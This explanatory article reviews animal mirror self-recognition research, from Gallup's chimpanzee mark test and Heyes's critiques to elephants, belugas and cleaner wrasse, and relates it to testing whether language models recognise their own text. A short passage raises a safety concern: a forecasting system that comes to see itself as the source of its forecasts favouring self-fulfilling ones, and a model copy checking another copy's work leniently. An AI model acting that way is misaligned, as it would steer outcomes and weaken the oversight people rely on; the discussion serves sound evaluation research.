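# Mirror self-recognition in animals and what it teaches about testing AI self-recognition

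## The mark test and the question now put to AI models

Mirror self-recognition is the ability to recognise one's reflection as oneself. Psychologists usually look for it with the mark test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup published in 1970. An experimenter puts a spot of colour on an animal where it can see the spot only in a mirror, then counts how often the animal touches the spot with and without a mirror present. Extra touches in front of the mirror count as evidence that the animal recognises the reflection as itself. Most animals that researchers have tested fail.

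In recent years researchers have asked a comparable question about artificial intelligence (AI) systems: can a system tell its own text or behavior from that of people and other systems? Both fields call their results "self-recognition", although their procedures differ a good deal. The debate over what an AI system's success shows also repeats much of an older debate about chimpanzees.

### Gallup's experiment

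Gallup told Chelsea Wald, for the Nautilus article *What Do Animals See in a Mirror?*, that he had the idea while shaving. In 1969 he was a new professor at Tulane University in Louisiana, with access to chimpanzees at a nearby primate centre. His report in *Science*, *Chimpanzees: Self-Recognition* (1970), is two pages long, and he described the procedure more fully in 1977. The Nautilus article counts two chimpanzees. *Simian Selves*, a history that runs from the mirror test to court cases over animal rights, gives four wild-born animals, and the psychologist C. M. Heyes also counts four, all preadolescent, in *Self-recognition in primates* (1995).

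As Gallup recounted in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), he kept each chimpanzee alone in a small cage in an otherwise empty room and gave it a full-length mirror for 10 days. He scored two kinds of behaviour. Social responses were those a chimpanzee would normally make to another chimpanzee, such as bobbing, vocalising and threatening. Self-directed responses were those in which a chimpanzee used the reflection to reach or inspect its own body. Social responses dominated at first, as one would expect from an animal that has never seen its own face and takes the reflection for a stranger. After the second or third day, the chimpanzees began to groom parts of their bodies that they could not see directly, pick food from between their teeth, blow bubbles and make faces. They also spent less time looking at the mirror after this change.

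Gallup already believed that the chimpanzees recognised themselves in the mirror. He doubted that his colleagues would take his word for it, so he designed the mark test to check his impression. In *The Mirror Test*, Gallup, Anderson and Shillito treat the test as a way to verify what an animal's spontaneous use of a mirror already suggests, so they give little weight to a touch to the mark when nothing else in the animal's behaviour indicates self-recognition.

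After the tenth day, Gallup took the mirror away and anaesthetised each chimpanzee. While it was unconscious, he painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear with bright red dye. A chimpanzee cannot see either spot without a reflecting surface, and the dye had no smell or feel, which Gallup had checked on his own skin some days before. After the chimpanzees woke, observers counted how often they happened to touch the marked skin without the mirror. Gallup then brought the mirror back, and the observers counted again.

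The chimpanzees touched the marked areas more than 25 times as often with the mirror present, and they reached for the eyebrow over twice as often as for the ear. Some looked at or sniffed the fingers that had touched the dye, although it had long since dried. The time the chimpanzees spent looking at the mirror also rose again. They rarely touched the marks without the mirror, so even a modest number of touches in front of it produces a large ratio. Heyes also objected that Gallup had published only group totals, not results for each animal, and she had further doubts, chiefly about the anaesthetic.

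For comparison, Gallup also anaesthetised and marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. When they first saw their reflections, they did not touch the marks and behaved as if they were facing another chimpanzee. Gallup concluded that the first group had learned to recognise themselves during their 10 days with a mirror.

For the other comparison, Gallup put three species of macaque (stump-tailed, rhesus and crab-eating) through the same procedure. None of them began to use the mirror to explore their own bodies or treated the dye as a mark on themselves. Accounts differ on how long they had with the mirror before they were marked. Gallup wrote in 1977 of up to 21 consecutive days, and *The Mirror Test* agrees, but *Mirror self-recognition* (Anderson and Gallup, 2015) gives 10 days for both apes and monkeys. Even after more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, a crab-eating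 macaque that Gallup tested later showed no convincing signs of self-recognition. A monkey that sees a person or a piece of food reflected can learn to turn round and go to the real thing, so the failure is not simply a general inability to understand mirrors.

In his 1970 report, Gallup called this result "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form", meaning an idea of oneself as an individual with a continuing identity. He and his colleagues later argued that an animal must already have some sense of self to work out correctly whose image it is. In 1977 he was more guarded, claiming a self-concept only to the extent that self-recognition implies a rudimentary one. Others, including Daniel Povinelli, a psychologist whom Gallup mentored, think an animal needs much less than a self-concept to pass the mark test.

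Gallup spent most of his career at the State University of New York at Albany and died in July 2026. In *Rest in Peace, Dr. Gordon G. Gallup, Jr*, Glenn Geher, founding president of the NorthEastern Evolutionary Psychology Society, lists Gallup's work on self-awareness in primates alongside his work on taste aversion, human mating and grip strength.

### When children pass

In 1972 the developmental psychologist Beulah Amsterdam tried a gentler version of the mark test on infants. *Just Before I Recognize Myself* describes how the mother put rouge on the side of her child's nose before the child saw a mirror. Towards the end of their first year, children mostly smile and vocalise at the reflection, as they might at a playmate. In the second year, some turn coy or avoid it. According to Gallup and colleagues, some children use the mirror to investigate the mark from about 18 months, and most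 do by the age of two. Anderson and Gallup give a range of 16 to 24 months.

Those ages come largely from places where mirrors are common in homes. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites work by Broesch and colleagues in which only two of 82 children in Kenya passed or showed any orientation toward the mark. The other 80 presumably had some idea of themselves. They may have had less experience of mirrors, or different habits about how a child should behave when something odd appears on its face. Gallup noted independent evidence that recognition has to be learned: people born with visual defects who gain normal sight through surgery at first react to a mirror as if it showed another person. Failing the mark test is therefore weak evidence that a child or animal lacks a sense of self.

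### Models, policies and their own output

A language model is a program that predicts text. Engineers train it on a very large body of writing. During training, the program estimates the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right token more probable next time. To write, the program computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models further trained to hold a conversation.

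A policy is the rule, usually held in a trained network, that gives a system's probability of taking each action in each situation. It is often written π(*a* | *s*), the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. For a chess program the actions are moves, and for a robot they are motor commands. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

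A system's own output is whatever its policy has produced, whether a paragraph or a run of moves in a game. The meaning of "own" is less clear when a company runs thousands of copies of one model at once. The copies share weights and habits of phrasing, but each works on a different conversation, and a model has no access to an earlier conversation unless somebody stores it and feeds it back in. So when researchers call a text a model's own, they generally mean that a program with those weights generated it on some occasion. The nearest human case might be a woman who has no memory of writing a letter and tries to tell from the wording whether it is hers.

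When researchers claim that a language model recognises itself, they usually mean that it told its own writing from that of others more often than it would by guessing. They collect texts from the model and from other writers, human or machine, remove the labels and ask the model which ones it wrote. In the paired version, the model chooses between two texts, so guessing gives the right answer half the time. In the single-text version, it judges one text alone, and the researchers have to include texts by others, because otherwise a model that claimed every text would get a perfect score. These texts serve as a control, as the count of mark touches without a mirror did for Gallup.

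Self-recognition in AI models matters for safety because some proposed designs rely on a system not knowing what it is. A system built purely to forecast events, as an outside observer, has no reason to consider the effects of its forecasts. If it came to represent itself as their source, it might start to favour forecasts that bring themselves about. Someone testing such a system could take recognition of its own outputs as a sign that the design had failed. That may be right, but distinguishing its own text from other text is different from having a representation of itself that guides its behaviour. Inferring the second from the first requires an argument, and Gallup's critics did not accept the equivalent inference for chimpanzees.

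A simpler arrangement, in which one copy of a model checks another copy's work, is more directly at risk because the check can fail if the checker is more lenient toward text like its own, whether or not it has any representation of itself.

### Four claims of different strength

People use the phrase "it recognises itself" for at least four claims, and each needs different evidence.

Discrimination is the weakest, and means only responding differently to what is one's own and what is not. A dog that sniffs another dog's scent for longer than its own discriminates, and so does a language model that assigns higher probability to its own text than to someone else's. A word processor could do this perfectly by comparing a file with a log of everything it has saved, so discrimination alone is not evidence of a self.

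Self-attribution means treating something as one's own, in words or in action. A chimpanzee does this in action when it sees a red mark in the mirror and reaches for its own brow rather than the glass. A model does it in words when it outputs "I wrote this" for its own texts and not for other people's. The words alone are weak evidence, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of first-person sentences, and can produce an "I" whether or not anything in the program corresponds to it. A test therefore has to rely on how accurate the answers are.

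A self-model is a lasting representation of one's own features that is used across different tasks. Some of the closest animal evidence comes from chimpanzee studies that Anderson and Gallup discuss. In one study, six chimpanzees that had passed the mark test used convex, concave and three-panelled mirrors to inspect themselves the first time they saw them. In another, researchers retested 12 chimpanzees after eight years, and 67% reacted as they had before. The ability looks lasting, but all these tasks involve a mirror, so they are weak evidence of use across different tasks. A language model with a self-model would have to use the same information about itself to identify its own text, predict how it would answer a question, and estimate which problems it will get wrong. Success at one of these tasks after being trained on it would not be enough.

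Consciousness, in the sense of having experiences, is the strongest claim. Gallup held that a chimpanzee that passes the mark test can become the object of its own attention, and he came to believe that passing indicates an ability to contemplate one's own thoughts. For a model, the equivalent claim would be that it has some experience when it processes a text and labels the text its own. It is hard to see how a score on an authorship test could be evidence for or against that. Consciousness also doesn't necessarily require the abilities described in the other claims. A macaque that ignores the dye on its face may still feel pain, and Gallup distinguished having an experience from being aware of having it.

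### Mirrors and photographs

A reflection moves when the viewer moves. Psychologists call this link between what one does and what one then perceives contingency. Gallup pointed out that the image never starts an encounter and only mimics. An animal that does not know what its own face looks like can still work out whose image it is by making an unusual movement and watching whether the image follows, which is called contingency testing. A photograph does not respond to movement, so an animal must already know what it looks like to recognise itself in one.

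Video can separate the two sources of information, because an experimenter can show it live or with a delay. Gallup and colleagues note that video studies with infants have shown that contingency cues are important to a child's growing understanding of its own image. In *Chimpanzees recognize their own delayed self-image*, three of five chimpanzees showed self-recognition with both live and delayed images. Staff had earlier seen those three, but not the other two, use mirrors and shiny surfaces to look into their own mouths. Recognition can evidently survive some delay between the viewer's movements and the image, at least in animals with that sort of history, but a delayed image still follows those movements eventually, while a photograph does not follow them at all.

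Most tests of language models resemble the photograph. The researcher gives the model a finished text, and nothing the model does changes it. The model has to judge by the text's style, content and predictability. A language model does have a feedback loop while it writes, because each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next. An authorship test usually removes that loop by presenting the complete text as part of someone else's message.

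The AI counterpart of a mirror would be a live set-up in which the system's outputs change what it receives next. For example, a program might have to work out which of several cursors on a screen its own commands are moving. A system could pass this test without knowing anything about its own style, or fail it despite identifying its own essays every time.

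## Tests on apes, elephants and whales: how strong the effect is

Gallup's chimpanzees touched their marks more than 25 times as often with a mirror as without one. Later experimenters found much smaller differences. In 1993 Povinelli and colleagues marked 30 chimpanzees and watched each for 30 minutes without a mirror and 30 minutes with one. They averaged 2.5 touches to the marks without the mirror and 3.9 with it. In 1991 Swartz and Evans watched 11 marked chimpanzees for the same two periods. These chimpanzees averaged 3.3 touches without the mirror and 2.9 with it, and only one touched its marks more with the mirror. Heyes collected these figures in 1995 to argue that the effect is modest and seldom statistically reliable.

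The chimpanzees differed widely from one another. In the mirror period, the standard deviation, which measures this spread, was 8.0 touches in the 1993 study and 7.19 in the 1991 study, at least double the average in each. The 11 animals in the 1991 study averaged 2.9 touches, so a standard deviation of 7.19 is possible only if a single chimpanzee made more than half of all the touches. This could happen if one or two animals used the mirror to find the mark and the rest did not, or if one animal happened to touch its face a lot. Comparing averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

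Anderson and Gallup wrote in their 2015 review that not all chimpanzees recognise themselves, just as not all humans do. Povinelli and colleagues studied 92 chimpanzees and found that only one of the 46 aged between two and six showed self-recognition. Signs of it were most common between the ages of eight and 15 and less common in older adults. When Heyes re-analysed the 38 chimpanzees in that project that had taken a mark test, she found no reliable link between age and passing. The two analyses used partly different measures, since Povinelli and colleagues also counted spontaneous self-inspection at the mirror as a sign of self-recognition.

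### The anaesthetic objection

Heyes's best-known objection, first published in 1994, is that recovery from the anaesthetic could explain why animals touched the marks more when the mirror was present. Experimenters anaesthetised the animals, marked them, waited a few hours, and then watched them first without the mirror and then with it. Chimpanzees often touch their own faces anyway. An animal that was still a little drowsy in the first half-hour would do so less than usual, then return towards its normal rate in the second. Some of the extra touches would land on the marks, whether or not the animal had learned anything from the mirror. Since the typical difference was only a touch or two, the recovery would not have to be steep or the same in every animal.

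The same idea could explain why monkeys fail. In 1984 Dimond and Harries counted 0.3 face touches per monkey in five minutes, against 6.1 per chimpanzee, so a monkey's face touching would rise little as it recovered from anaesthetic. Suarez and Gallup later counted 4.2 in a different species of monkey, watched indoors in small groups. Heyes objected that they had compared this figure with Dimond and Harries's figure for chimpanzees instead of observing chimpanzees in the same way. She expected good evidence that apes can use mirrors to inspect themselves to turn up eventually, but thought that nobody had produced it yet.

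Gallup and several colleagues replied in *Animal Behaviour* in 1995, and Heyes answered them in the same issue. They pointed to Gallup's comparison chimpanzees, which had not seen a mirror before he marked them and did not touch their marks. Heyes considered this control inadequate. She suggested, when discussing another study, that chimpanzees may touch themselves less while responding to what looks like another chimpanzee. The same could be true of Gallup's comparison chimpanzees.

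Gallup's side also argued that most touches came soon after the mirror returned, and that the test had worked anywhere from two to seven hours after the injection. Heyes could find no published counts of when the touches came. Even if most came early, the animal may simply have become more active because a mirror had appeared. The two studies her opponents cited on the delays had waited about three and about five hours, and the one with the longer wait had used a larger dose.

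The most direct reply would be a pass by an animal marked without anaesthetic. Gallup and his colleagues listed four such studies. Heyes objected that in three of them the animals could have felt the marking or otherwise detected the marks without a mirror. She liked the design of the fourth, in which Calhoun and Thompson put dye on one ear of a two-year-old chimpanzee called Barash and the plain solvent on the other. However, they reported only a positive result, without counts. Robert (1986) marked a chimpanzee and an orangutan while they slept, and neither touched the marks more with a mirror present. Gallup's side thought these two were too young to pass. Heyes called that special pleading because the 1993 data showed no reliable age effect, but two young animals are not much support for her hypothesis either.

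### The experiment Heyes proposed

Heyes described an experiment that would answer the objection while still using anaesthetic. Each chimpanzee would get several days with a mirror and then, under anaesthetic, the same two marks that Gallup used. Cameras would record it for 30 minutes without the mirror and 30 minutes with it. Nobody would be in the room, to avoid the problem of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small unintended cues from the people around it. Observers would later count touches to the marked eyebrow and ear and to the unmarked ones, ideally without knowing which were which, perhaps because the camera's filter made the dye invisible on video.

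This gives four counts for each animal, and all four are necessary. Suppose a chimpanzee usually touches each area twice in half an hour.

| What is really happening | No mirror, marked | No mirror, unmarked | Mirror, marked | Mirror, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The animal is recovering from anaesthetic | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| The dye itches | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| The animal sees the mark in the mirror | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

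A researcher who counts only touches to the marks, as Gallup did in 1970, sees a rise from two to five in both the first and third cases. One who compares marked with unmarked skin only while the mirror is present sees five against two in both the second and third cases. Self-inspection differs from the other explanations because the gap between marked and unmarked skin appears when the mirror is introduced. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the mark) depends on another (the mirror).

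Gallup and his colleagues had run part of this comparison on a chimpanzee named Megan, who touched her marked eye and ear more than the unmarked ones in front of the mirror. But they had not shown that this difference was smaller without the mirror, so, as Heyes noted, an itch or a habit of touching one side would explain the result equally well.

Anderson and Gallup cite *Chimpanzees Recognize Themselves in Mirrors* (Povinelli, Gallup and others, 1997) among the work that they say led to "repeated replication and confirmation" of mirror self-recognition in great apes. Complete controls are still far from standard, however. Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues, who ran 135 mark tests on 51 wild baboons for *Wild recognition* (2025), complain that most studies use very small samples and leave out a control condition.

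*Through the looking glass* (Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues, 2022) included several of Heyes's precautions in a test of four bottlenose dolphins, which cannot touch a mark. The researchers put yellow dye around one of each dolphin's eyes and transparent dye around the other, so that both sides felt the same. In other sessions both eyes got transparent dye. Nobody stood by the pool during the test, and the researchers measured which side each dolphin turned to the mirror. Three of the four spent more time at the mirror when they had a yellow mark. The three males usually swam anticlockwise, which put their right eye towards the mirror, but this preference reversed when the yellow mark was on the left.

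Loth and colleagues did not test the marked dolphins without a mirror, which would be hard to do in a pool because the water's surface reflects from underneath. One male, Darwin, ignored the mirror but repeatedly hung just below the surface and turned his yellow side towards it. The researchers also tested whether dolphins simply like looking at yellow marks. At one of the two zoos, they could watch a dolphin looking at a marked companion through a net, and it spent no more time looking at a yellow mark than at a transparent one.

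### Monkeys and gorillas

Monkeys have failed mirror tests under a wide range of conditions. Anderson and Gallup (2011) list several in *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?*: early and prolonged exposure, mirrors that monkeys can handle, and mirrors angled so that monkeys can avoid eye contact with their reflections. Rhesus monkeys that had lived with a mirror for years mostly ignored it, but when researchers moved it to the other side of the cage, the monkeys began threatening their reflections again. In a follow-up five years later, researchers turned the mirror away from two monkeys for several days. When they turned it back, both monkeys reacted as if to unfamiliar animals.

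A monkey might recognise itself and not care about a spot of dye, so in 1980 Gallup, Wallnau and Suarez added a second mark where the monkey could see it directly. Rhesus monkeys readily investigated such marks, so lack of interest is unlikely to explain why they ignored the mark on the head. Other researchers tried to make the head mark more attractive. Heschl and Burkart marked marmosets with chocolate cream, and some tried to lick the chocolate in the mirror. Suddendorf and Collier-Baker used cake icing on gibbons and siamangs, the small apes, and all of them failed the test.

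Claims of success in monkeys have not held up well. In 1995 Hauser and colleagues reported that cotton-top tamarins touched their white crests after researchers dyed them, but the same laboratory failed to repeat the result in 2001. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (Rajala and colleagues, 2010) reported that some monkeys with acrylic blocks fixed to their skulls for brain recordings handled the blocks while looking in a mirror. Anderson and Gallup objected that a monkey can feel such a block, that the paper did not report how often the monkeys handled the blocks while looking elsewhere, and that the same monkeys failed an ordinary mark test.

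It is harder to tell whether gorillas recognize themselves. In *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* (1981), Suarez and Gallup reported that their gorillas took a keen interest in a mark on the wrist but never investigated the one on the brow. Shillito and colleagues suspected that gorillas, which avoid direct eye contact, do not look at the reflection long enough to learn from it, so they gave two adults an angled mirror for about 45 minutes a day over 33 days. Both animals still attended to the wrist mark and ignored the mark on the head.

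Some individual gorillas appear to pass. Koko, a gorilla trained in sign language, touched the target area nearly 50 times when it carried a real mark and she could see herself, but almost never after a pretended marking. In a more strictly controlled test, Xebo, a 17-year-old zoo gorilla, touched his mark significantly more with a mirror than without one. Otto, aged 45, made the most mark-directed movements when he had a mirror, although he never otherwise used it to explore his body. Researchers later trained Mopie, one of the two gorillas that had failed with the angled mirror, to trade stickers for food, and he then peeled a sticker off his head after looking in a mirror.

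Anderson and Gallup conclude that some gorillas may be able to recognize themselves in a mirror. To explain why this ability shows up so unevenly, they mention that close contact with people may bring it out where it is otherwise dormant, or that gorillas may be losing it as their social life changes over evolutionary time. Under either explanation, a gorilla's result would depend on more than its species.

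### One elephant and one whale

The evidence for Asian elephants comes from a single animal. According to *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*, a 2023 review, one of three elephants in a study touched the mark, while the other two examined themselves in the mirror but did not touch the mark. The one that touched it was Happy, at the Bronx Zoo in New York. *Legal Personhood for Animals*, which names her, reports four elephants instead of three. Two other elephants had failed in 1989, although they could use a mirror to find hidden food. Anderson and Gallup add that Happy later failed a retest.

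If Happy's pass was genuine, at least one Asian elephant can recognise itself, and no number of failures by other elephants would refute that. The failures are evidence of how many elephants can, but five elephants are too few to settle it. Even if a quarter of all Asian elephants could pass, a researcher who tested five would see no passes about 24% of the time. A lone pass also depends heavily on the quality of one test. If Happy touched the mark by chance or because she felt the paint, there would be no positive result left. The chimpanzee evidence does not have this weakness, because several laboratories have found chimpanzees that pass.

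*Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, published by Mildener, Buchman and colleagues in May 2026, raises the same difficulty. The researchers analysed video recorded in 2001 of four females that lived together at the New York Aquarium. They fixed either a mirror or a sheet of clear plexiglass to a pool window. Two of the whales rarely came near it. From the second mirror session on, the other two, 21-year-old Natasha and her seven-year-old daughter Maris, blew bubbles in front of the mirror and bit them, which the researchers interpreted as watching themselves play.

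Maris performed 68 such self-directed acts at the mirror and none at the plexiglass. However, based on the study's percentages, she spent nearly an hour and a half at the mirror and under three minutes at the plexiglass, so she had little opportunity to do anything there.

For the mark tests, trainers drew a shape in black lipstick at feeding time, on a part of the body that the whale could see only in the mirror. In sham tests they drew a shape that left no visible mark. A whale passed if it turned the marked area to the mirror. Maris passed none of her 15 tests. Natasha passed one of the 13 that the researchers could analyse. In her 17 sham tests at the mirror, she never turned the sham-marked area towards it. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because a single pass placed at random among those 30 tests would fall on a real mark 43% of the time.

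The case for Natasha therefore depends on her third test, when the mark was behind her right ear. She spent 220 seconds at the mirror after the marking, compared with 23 seconds before it, and kept the marked side towards the mirror for 85% of that time, up from 35%. She also pressed the marked area against the mirror on six of nine laps of the pool, but she could have been rubbing at something she felt. In the earlier mirror sessions, both whales had turned their right eye to the mirror more often than their left, so they were more likely to turn a mark on the right towards the mirror by accident than one on the left.

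The mirror was also two-way, with a camera behind it. In a pilot study, Loth and colleagues found that dolphins could see through such mirrors at close range, and that movements other researchers call self-directed seemed to be associated with the use of two-way mirrors. Mildener and colleagues kept the space behind their mirror dark and had a diver confirm that it looked like an ordinary mirror from the pool.

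### When the animal does not care about the mark

In the ten analysed tests after her third, Natasha never again came to the mirror after being marked. Mildener and colleagues do not know why, but they note that some chimpanzees pass their first mark test and then lose interest in later ones. The dolphins' looks at the mirror lasted about a second and a half on average, and Loth and colleagues think animals should quickly lose interest in a mark that has no consequences.

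If so, repeating the test on the same animal can produce false negatives, in which an animal that has the ability fails the test. A researcher who had marked Natasha only in her later sessions would have recorded no response. Repetition also makes it more likely that a chance movement will look like a pass. If a whale had a 5% chance of seeming to pass by accident in each test, the 28 analysed mark tests on Natasha and Maris would produce at least one such pass about three times in four. The whales never seemed to pass a sham test, which suggests that the accident rate was not much higher than 5%, but there were too few sham tests to rule out 5% itself.

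Heyes wrote in 1996 that an experiment can never show definitively that an animal lacks a capacity, only fail to give a reason for believing that the animal has it. A failure is still stronger evidence when researchers have separately checked the animal's interest in marks. The gorillas and rhesus monkeys that investigated marks they could see directly but ignored the ones on their heads give better evidence of inability than a whale that stays at the other end of the pool.

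Low interest in mirrors may also affect elephants' results. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, point out that only a few species with a keen interest in their own reflection have passed the mirror test. They gave elephants a task that needs no mirror. Each elephant had to stand on a mat, pick up a stick tied to the mat and hand it to an experimenter, which it could do only after getting off the mat. The elephants got off significantly more often than in control trials where they could hand over the stick while standing on the mat. This is evidence that an elephant can treat its own body as an obstacle, although the task does not test whether it knows what it looks like.

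## The cleaner wrasse: a fish that passes, and the dispute over it

The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, is a reef fish that grows to about 15 centimetres and feeds on parasites and mucus picked off larger fish, its "clients". The parasites are mostly tiny crustaceans that look like dark specks, so a spot on the skin matters to this species. We can't confidently say the same of an elephant or a beluga. The wrasse can also respond to a spot on itself by scraping its body against rock or sand, as many fish do to get rid of parasites and irritants.

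Masanori Kohda's group at Osaka City University chose the species for these reasons. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (Kohda, Hotta and colleagues, 2019) reported that three of four fish passed. Expert reviewers disagreed about the paper, so the journal published a commentary by the primatologist Frans de Waal beside it. Months earlier, Quanta Magazine's *A Self-Aware Fish Raises Doubts About a Cognitive Test* (2018) had reported that some scientists considered the result revolutionary, while others considered it a red herring.

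### Scraping at the mirror

Kohda and colleagues kept ten wild-caught fish in separate tanks and uncovered a mirror along one wall of each. Seven immediately fought their reflections mouth to mouth, but the fighting stopped within a week. During that week, the seven also began to move oddly in front of the mirror, for example by approaching it upside down or dashing along it. Each fish had one or two favourite movements, and on the third and fourth days they averaged about 36 an hour. They did none of this when they faced a live fish through a clear divider. The researchers argued that the movements met the criteria others had used for contingency testing in apes and elephants.

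For the mark test, the researchers anaesthetised each fish at night and injected a little elastomer, a soft plastic used to tag fish, just under the skin. They first used a transparent sham mark, and later a brown one measuring one millimetre by two, about the size and colour of a parasite. A fish cannot see its own throat without a mirror. Of the four fish marked on the throat, three scraped their throats on the tank floor or a rock, 37 times in total, and only when the mark was brown and the mirror uncovered. Four other fish were marked on the head and also scraped the mark more, but three of them had been scraping their faces before they got the brown mark, so the researchers counted only throat scraping.

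Behaviour at the mirror in the first two weeks poorly predicted which fish would scrape their throats. The fish that scraped most, 16 times, was one of three that had hardly fought the reflection or made odd movements in front of it. Another fish did both and never scraped its throat.

Because four fish is a small sample, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues repeated the test on eight more, with new experimenters in the same laboratory, in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022). All eight scraped their throats when they had a brown mark and a mirror, on average 2.3 times an hour. None did so when they were unmarked or sham-marked, or when the mirror was covered. Six more fish passed in a second experiment, bringing the total to 14 out of 14. By late 2025, 37 of 38 fish had passed, according to *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness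 in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025). Kohda's group reports a pass rate of roughly 40% among the 97 chimpanzees tested.

Heyes's anaesthetic objection is weaker here than against the chimpanzee studies. The wrasses never scraped their throats in the control conditions, so even two or three scrapes an hour stand out. They scraped the rest of the body about as often with the mirror covered (3.7 times an hour) as with it uncovered (3.8), whereas a fish that was simply becoming livelier should have scraped more everywhere.

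There is still reason for caution because all of these studies come from Kohda's group, and Gallup and the psychologist James Anderson want positive results from more than one laboratory. In the abstract of their 2020 paper, *Self-Recognition in Animals*, they find convincing evidence only for humans and some great apes.

### Whether the fish can feel the mark

Kohda's group could not paint on a mark as Gallup had, because a wrasse lives in water and is covered in mucus, so they injected the mark. De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, thought the injection was probably painful, or at least irritating. The transparent mark showed that sensation alone does not make a fish scrape its throat, but a fish might scrape if it felt something there and also saw a spot there in the mirror. De Waal compared the wrasses to the rhesus monkeys with implants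 in their skulls, and called this kind of test a "Felt Mark Test". Kohda and colleagues had conceded that they could not rule out a combination of sight and touch.

They then tested the idea in two ways. In one experiment, they gave each of six fish a blue, a green and a brown mark on different nights, in varying order. The injection was the same each time, and the spot was always visible in the mirror. All six scraped at the brown mark, and none scraped at the blue or the green one, so feeling an injection and seeing a spot are evidently not enough to make the fish scrape.

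In the other experiment, the researchers injected the brown elastomer into six new fish at a depth of about three millimetres, instead of less than one, assuming the fish would feel it. These fish scraped their throats 2.5 times an hour without a mirror and 2.75 times with one. The 14 fish with ordinary brown marks never scraped their throats in 28 hours of observation without a mirror.

This makes it unlikely that the ordinary mark itches much, but de Waal's argument doesn't require a strong itch. A sensation too weak to make a fish scrape by itself might still do so when the fish also sees what looks like a parasite. Ruling this out would require a test without an injection, which the group later ran using photographs.

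### Whether the fish is signalling to another fish

Gallup told National Geographic that a wrasse scraping its throat might instead be trying to alert "the other fish" in the mirror to a parasite on that fish's throat. He was not surprised that a cleaner looked longer at such a spot on what seemed to be another fish. He thought its strange postures might be ways it had learned to get the other fish to show the spot more clearly.

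De Waal also worried that the wrasse might have taken the reflection for another fish carrying a parasite. He pointed out that scraping is a fixed action that many fish perform anyway, and said the most compelling evidence would be behaviour that never occurs without a mirror. He conceded, however, that one would not expect an animal to scrape itself if it thought it was looking at another animal.

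Cleaner wrasse bite parasites off other fish, known as clients. Kohda and colleagues chose the species partly because a wrasse that mistook its reflection for a client should peck at the glass and so fail the test. The marmosets that tried to lick chocolate off their reflections made the same mistake. But a wrasse may treat a fellow cleaner differently from a client, in which case the absence of pecking is weaker evidence of self-recognition.

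In a more direct check, the researchers let the fish see a real neighbour with a parasite-like mark. They used six fish that had already passed, and housed them in pairs on either side of a clear partition until they had mostly stopped fighting. They then put brown marks on the fish's throats. No fish scraped its throat in two hours. At the rate Kohda and colleagues had recorded in front of mirrors, the six would have scraped about 28 times in total. This is good evidence against Gallup's reading, although a neighbour may not show its throat as clearly as a reflection, which tilts upwards exactly when the viewer does.

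The group also tested whether moving the mirror would make the wrasses attack their reflections, since it had made rhesus monkeys start threatening theirs again. They put six wrasses that had passed the mark test in a new tank with a mirror at one end and, three days later, a mirror at the other end. None attacked its reflection in either place. This ruled out the possibility that the wrasses had merely learned to ignore a fish in a particular spot, but Kohda and colleagues acknowledged that they might have got used to one particular "other fish" and recognised it wherever it appeared.

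### Its own face in a photograph

All the tests so far involved a moving image, so a wrasse could have passed them by contingency alone. A photograph removes that cue.

For *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023), Kohda, Bshary and colleagues photographed ten fish that had never seen a mirror. They showed each fish its own picture and a stranger's through the glass of its tank, for five minutes each. The fish then lived with a mirror, and all ten passed the mark test. Afterwards each fish saw four pictures: itself, a stranger, its own face on a stranger's body, and a stranger's face on its own body. The researchers made the last two with image-editing software. They also flipped each fish's own face left to right, because that is how it had looked in the mirror.

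| Photograph | Average attacks in 5 minutes, before any mirror | After passing the mark test |
|---|---|---|
| Own face, own body | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| Stranger's face, stranger's body | 26.6 | 20.2 |
| Own face, stranger's body | not shown | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face, own body | not shown | 19.0 |

The composites show that the face determined whether the fish attacked. They attacked pictures of their own body with a strange face, but not pictures of a strange body with their own face.

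Before they had used a mirror, the fish attacked their own picture about as often as a stranger's, so they must have learned their faces from the reflection. The photograph tests therefore do not rule out a role for contingency. Kohda and colleagues suggest that a wrasse first uses matching movements to work out that the reflection is its own, and only then forms a lasting image of its face. The tests do show that the fish does not need movement every time it recognises itself.

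It does not exclude the simpler possibility that the fish had merely got used to the face in the mirror, which had been there for days and had done no harm. Territorial animals often tolerate a neighbour they know while it stays in its place, but attack it if it goes away and comes back. Biologists call this the dear enemy relationship. The researchers used it to compare a fish's own face with a familiar one. Eight fish lived beside a neighbour for four days, spent a day without seeing it, and then saw a photograph with its face. They attacked the photograph an average of 9.1 times in five minutes. After a similar day without a mirror, they attacked their own face only 1.5 times, and they attacked a stranger's 17.5 times.

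The comparison was not quite fair, because these eight fish had passed the mark test several months earlier and had lived with a mirror ever since. Their own faces were far more familiar to them than the face of a neighbour they had known for four days. Kohda and colleagues knew this, but argued that if a fish took its own face for a neighbour's, the day's absence should have made that face threatening however familiar it was. That may be so, but a neighbour the fish had known for several months would have been a better control.

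The photographs also let the researchers run a mark test without marking the fish. They took eight fish that had lived with a mirror for a week but had never been marked, and showed each one its own photograph with a brown spot added to the throat. Six of the eight scraped their own unmarked throats. None did so when shown an unmarked photograph of itself or a marked photograph of a familiar fish. These results address several objections. The fish had no injection to feel and no movement to match, and their lack of response to a familiar fish with an apparent parasite is hard to reconcile with the idea that scraping is a signal.

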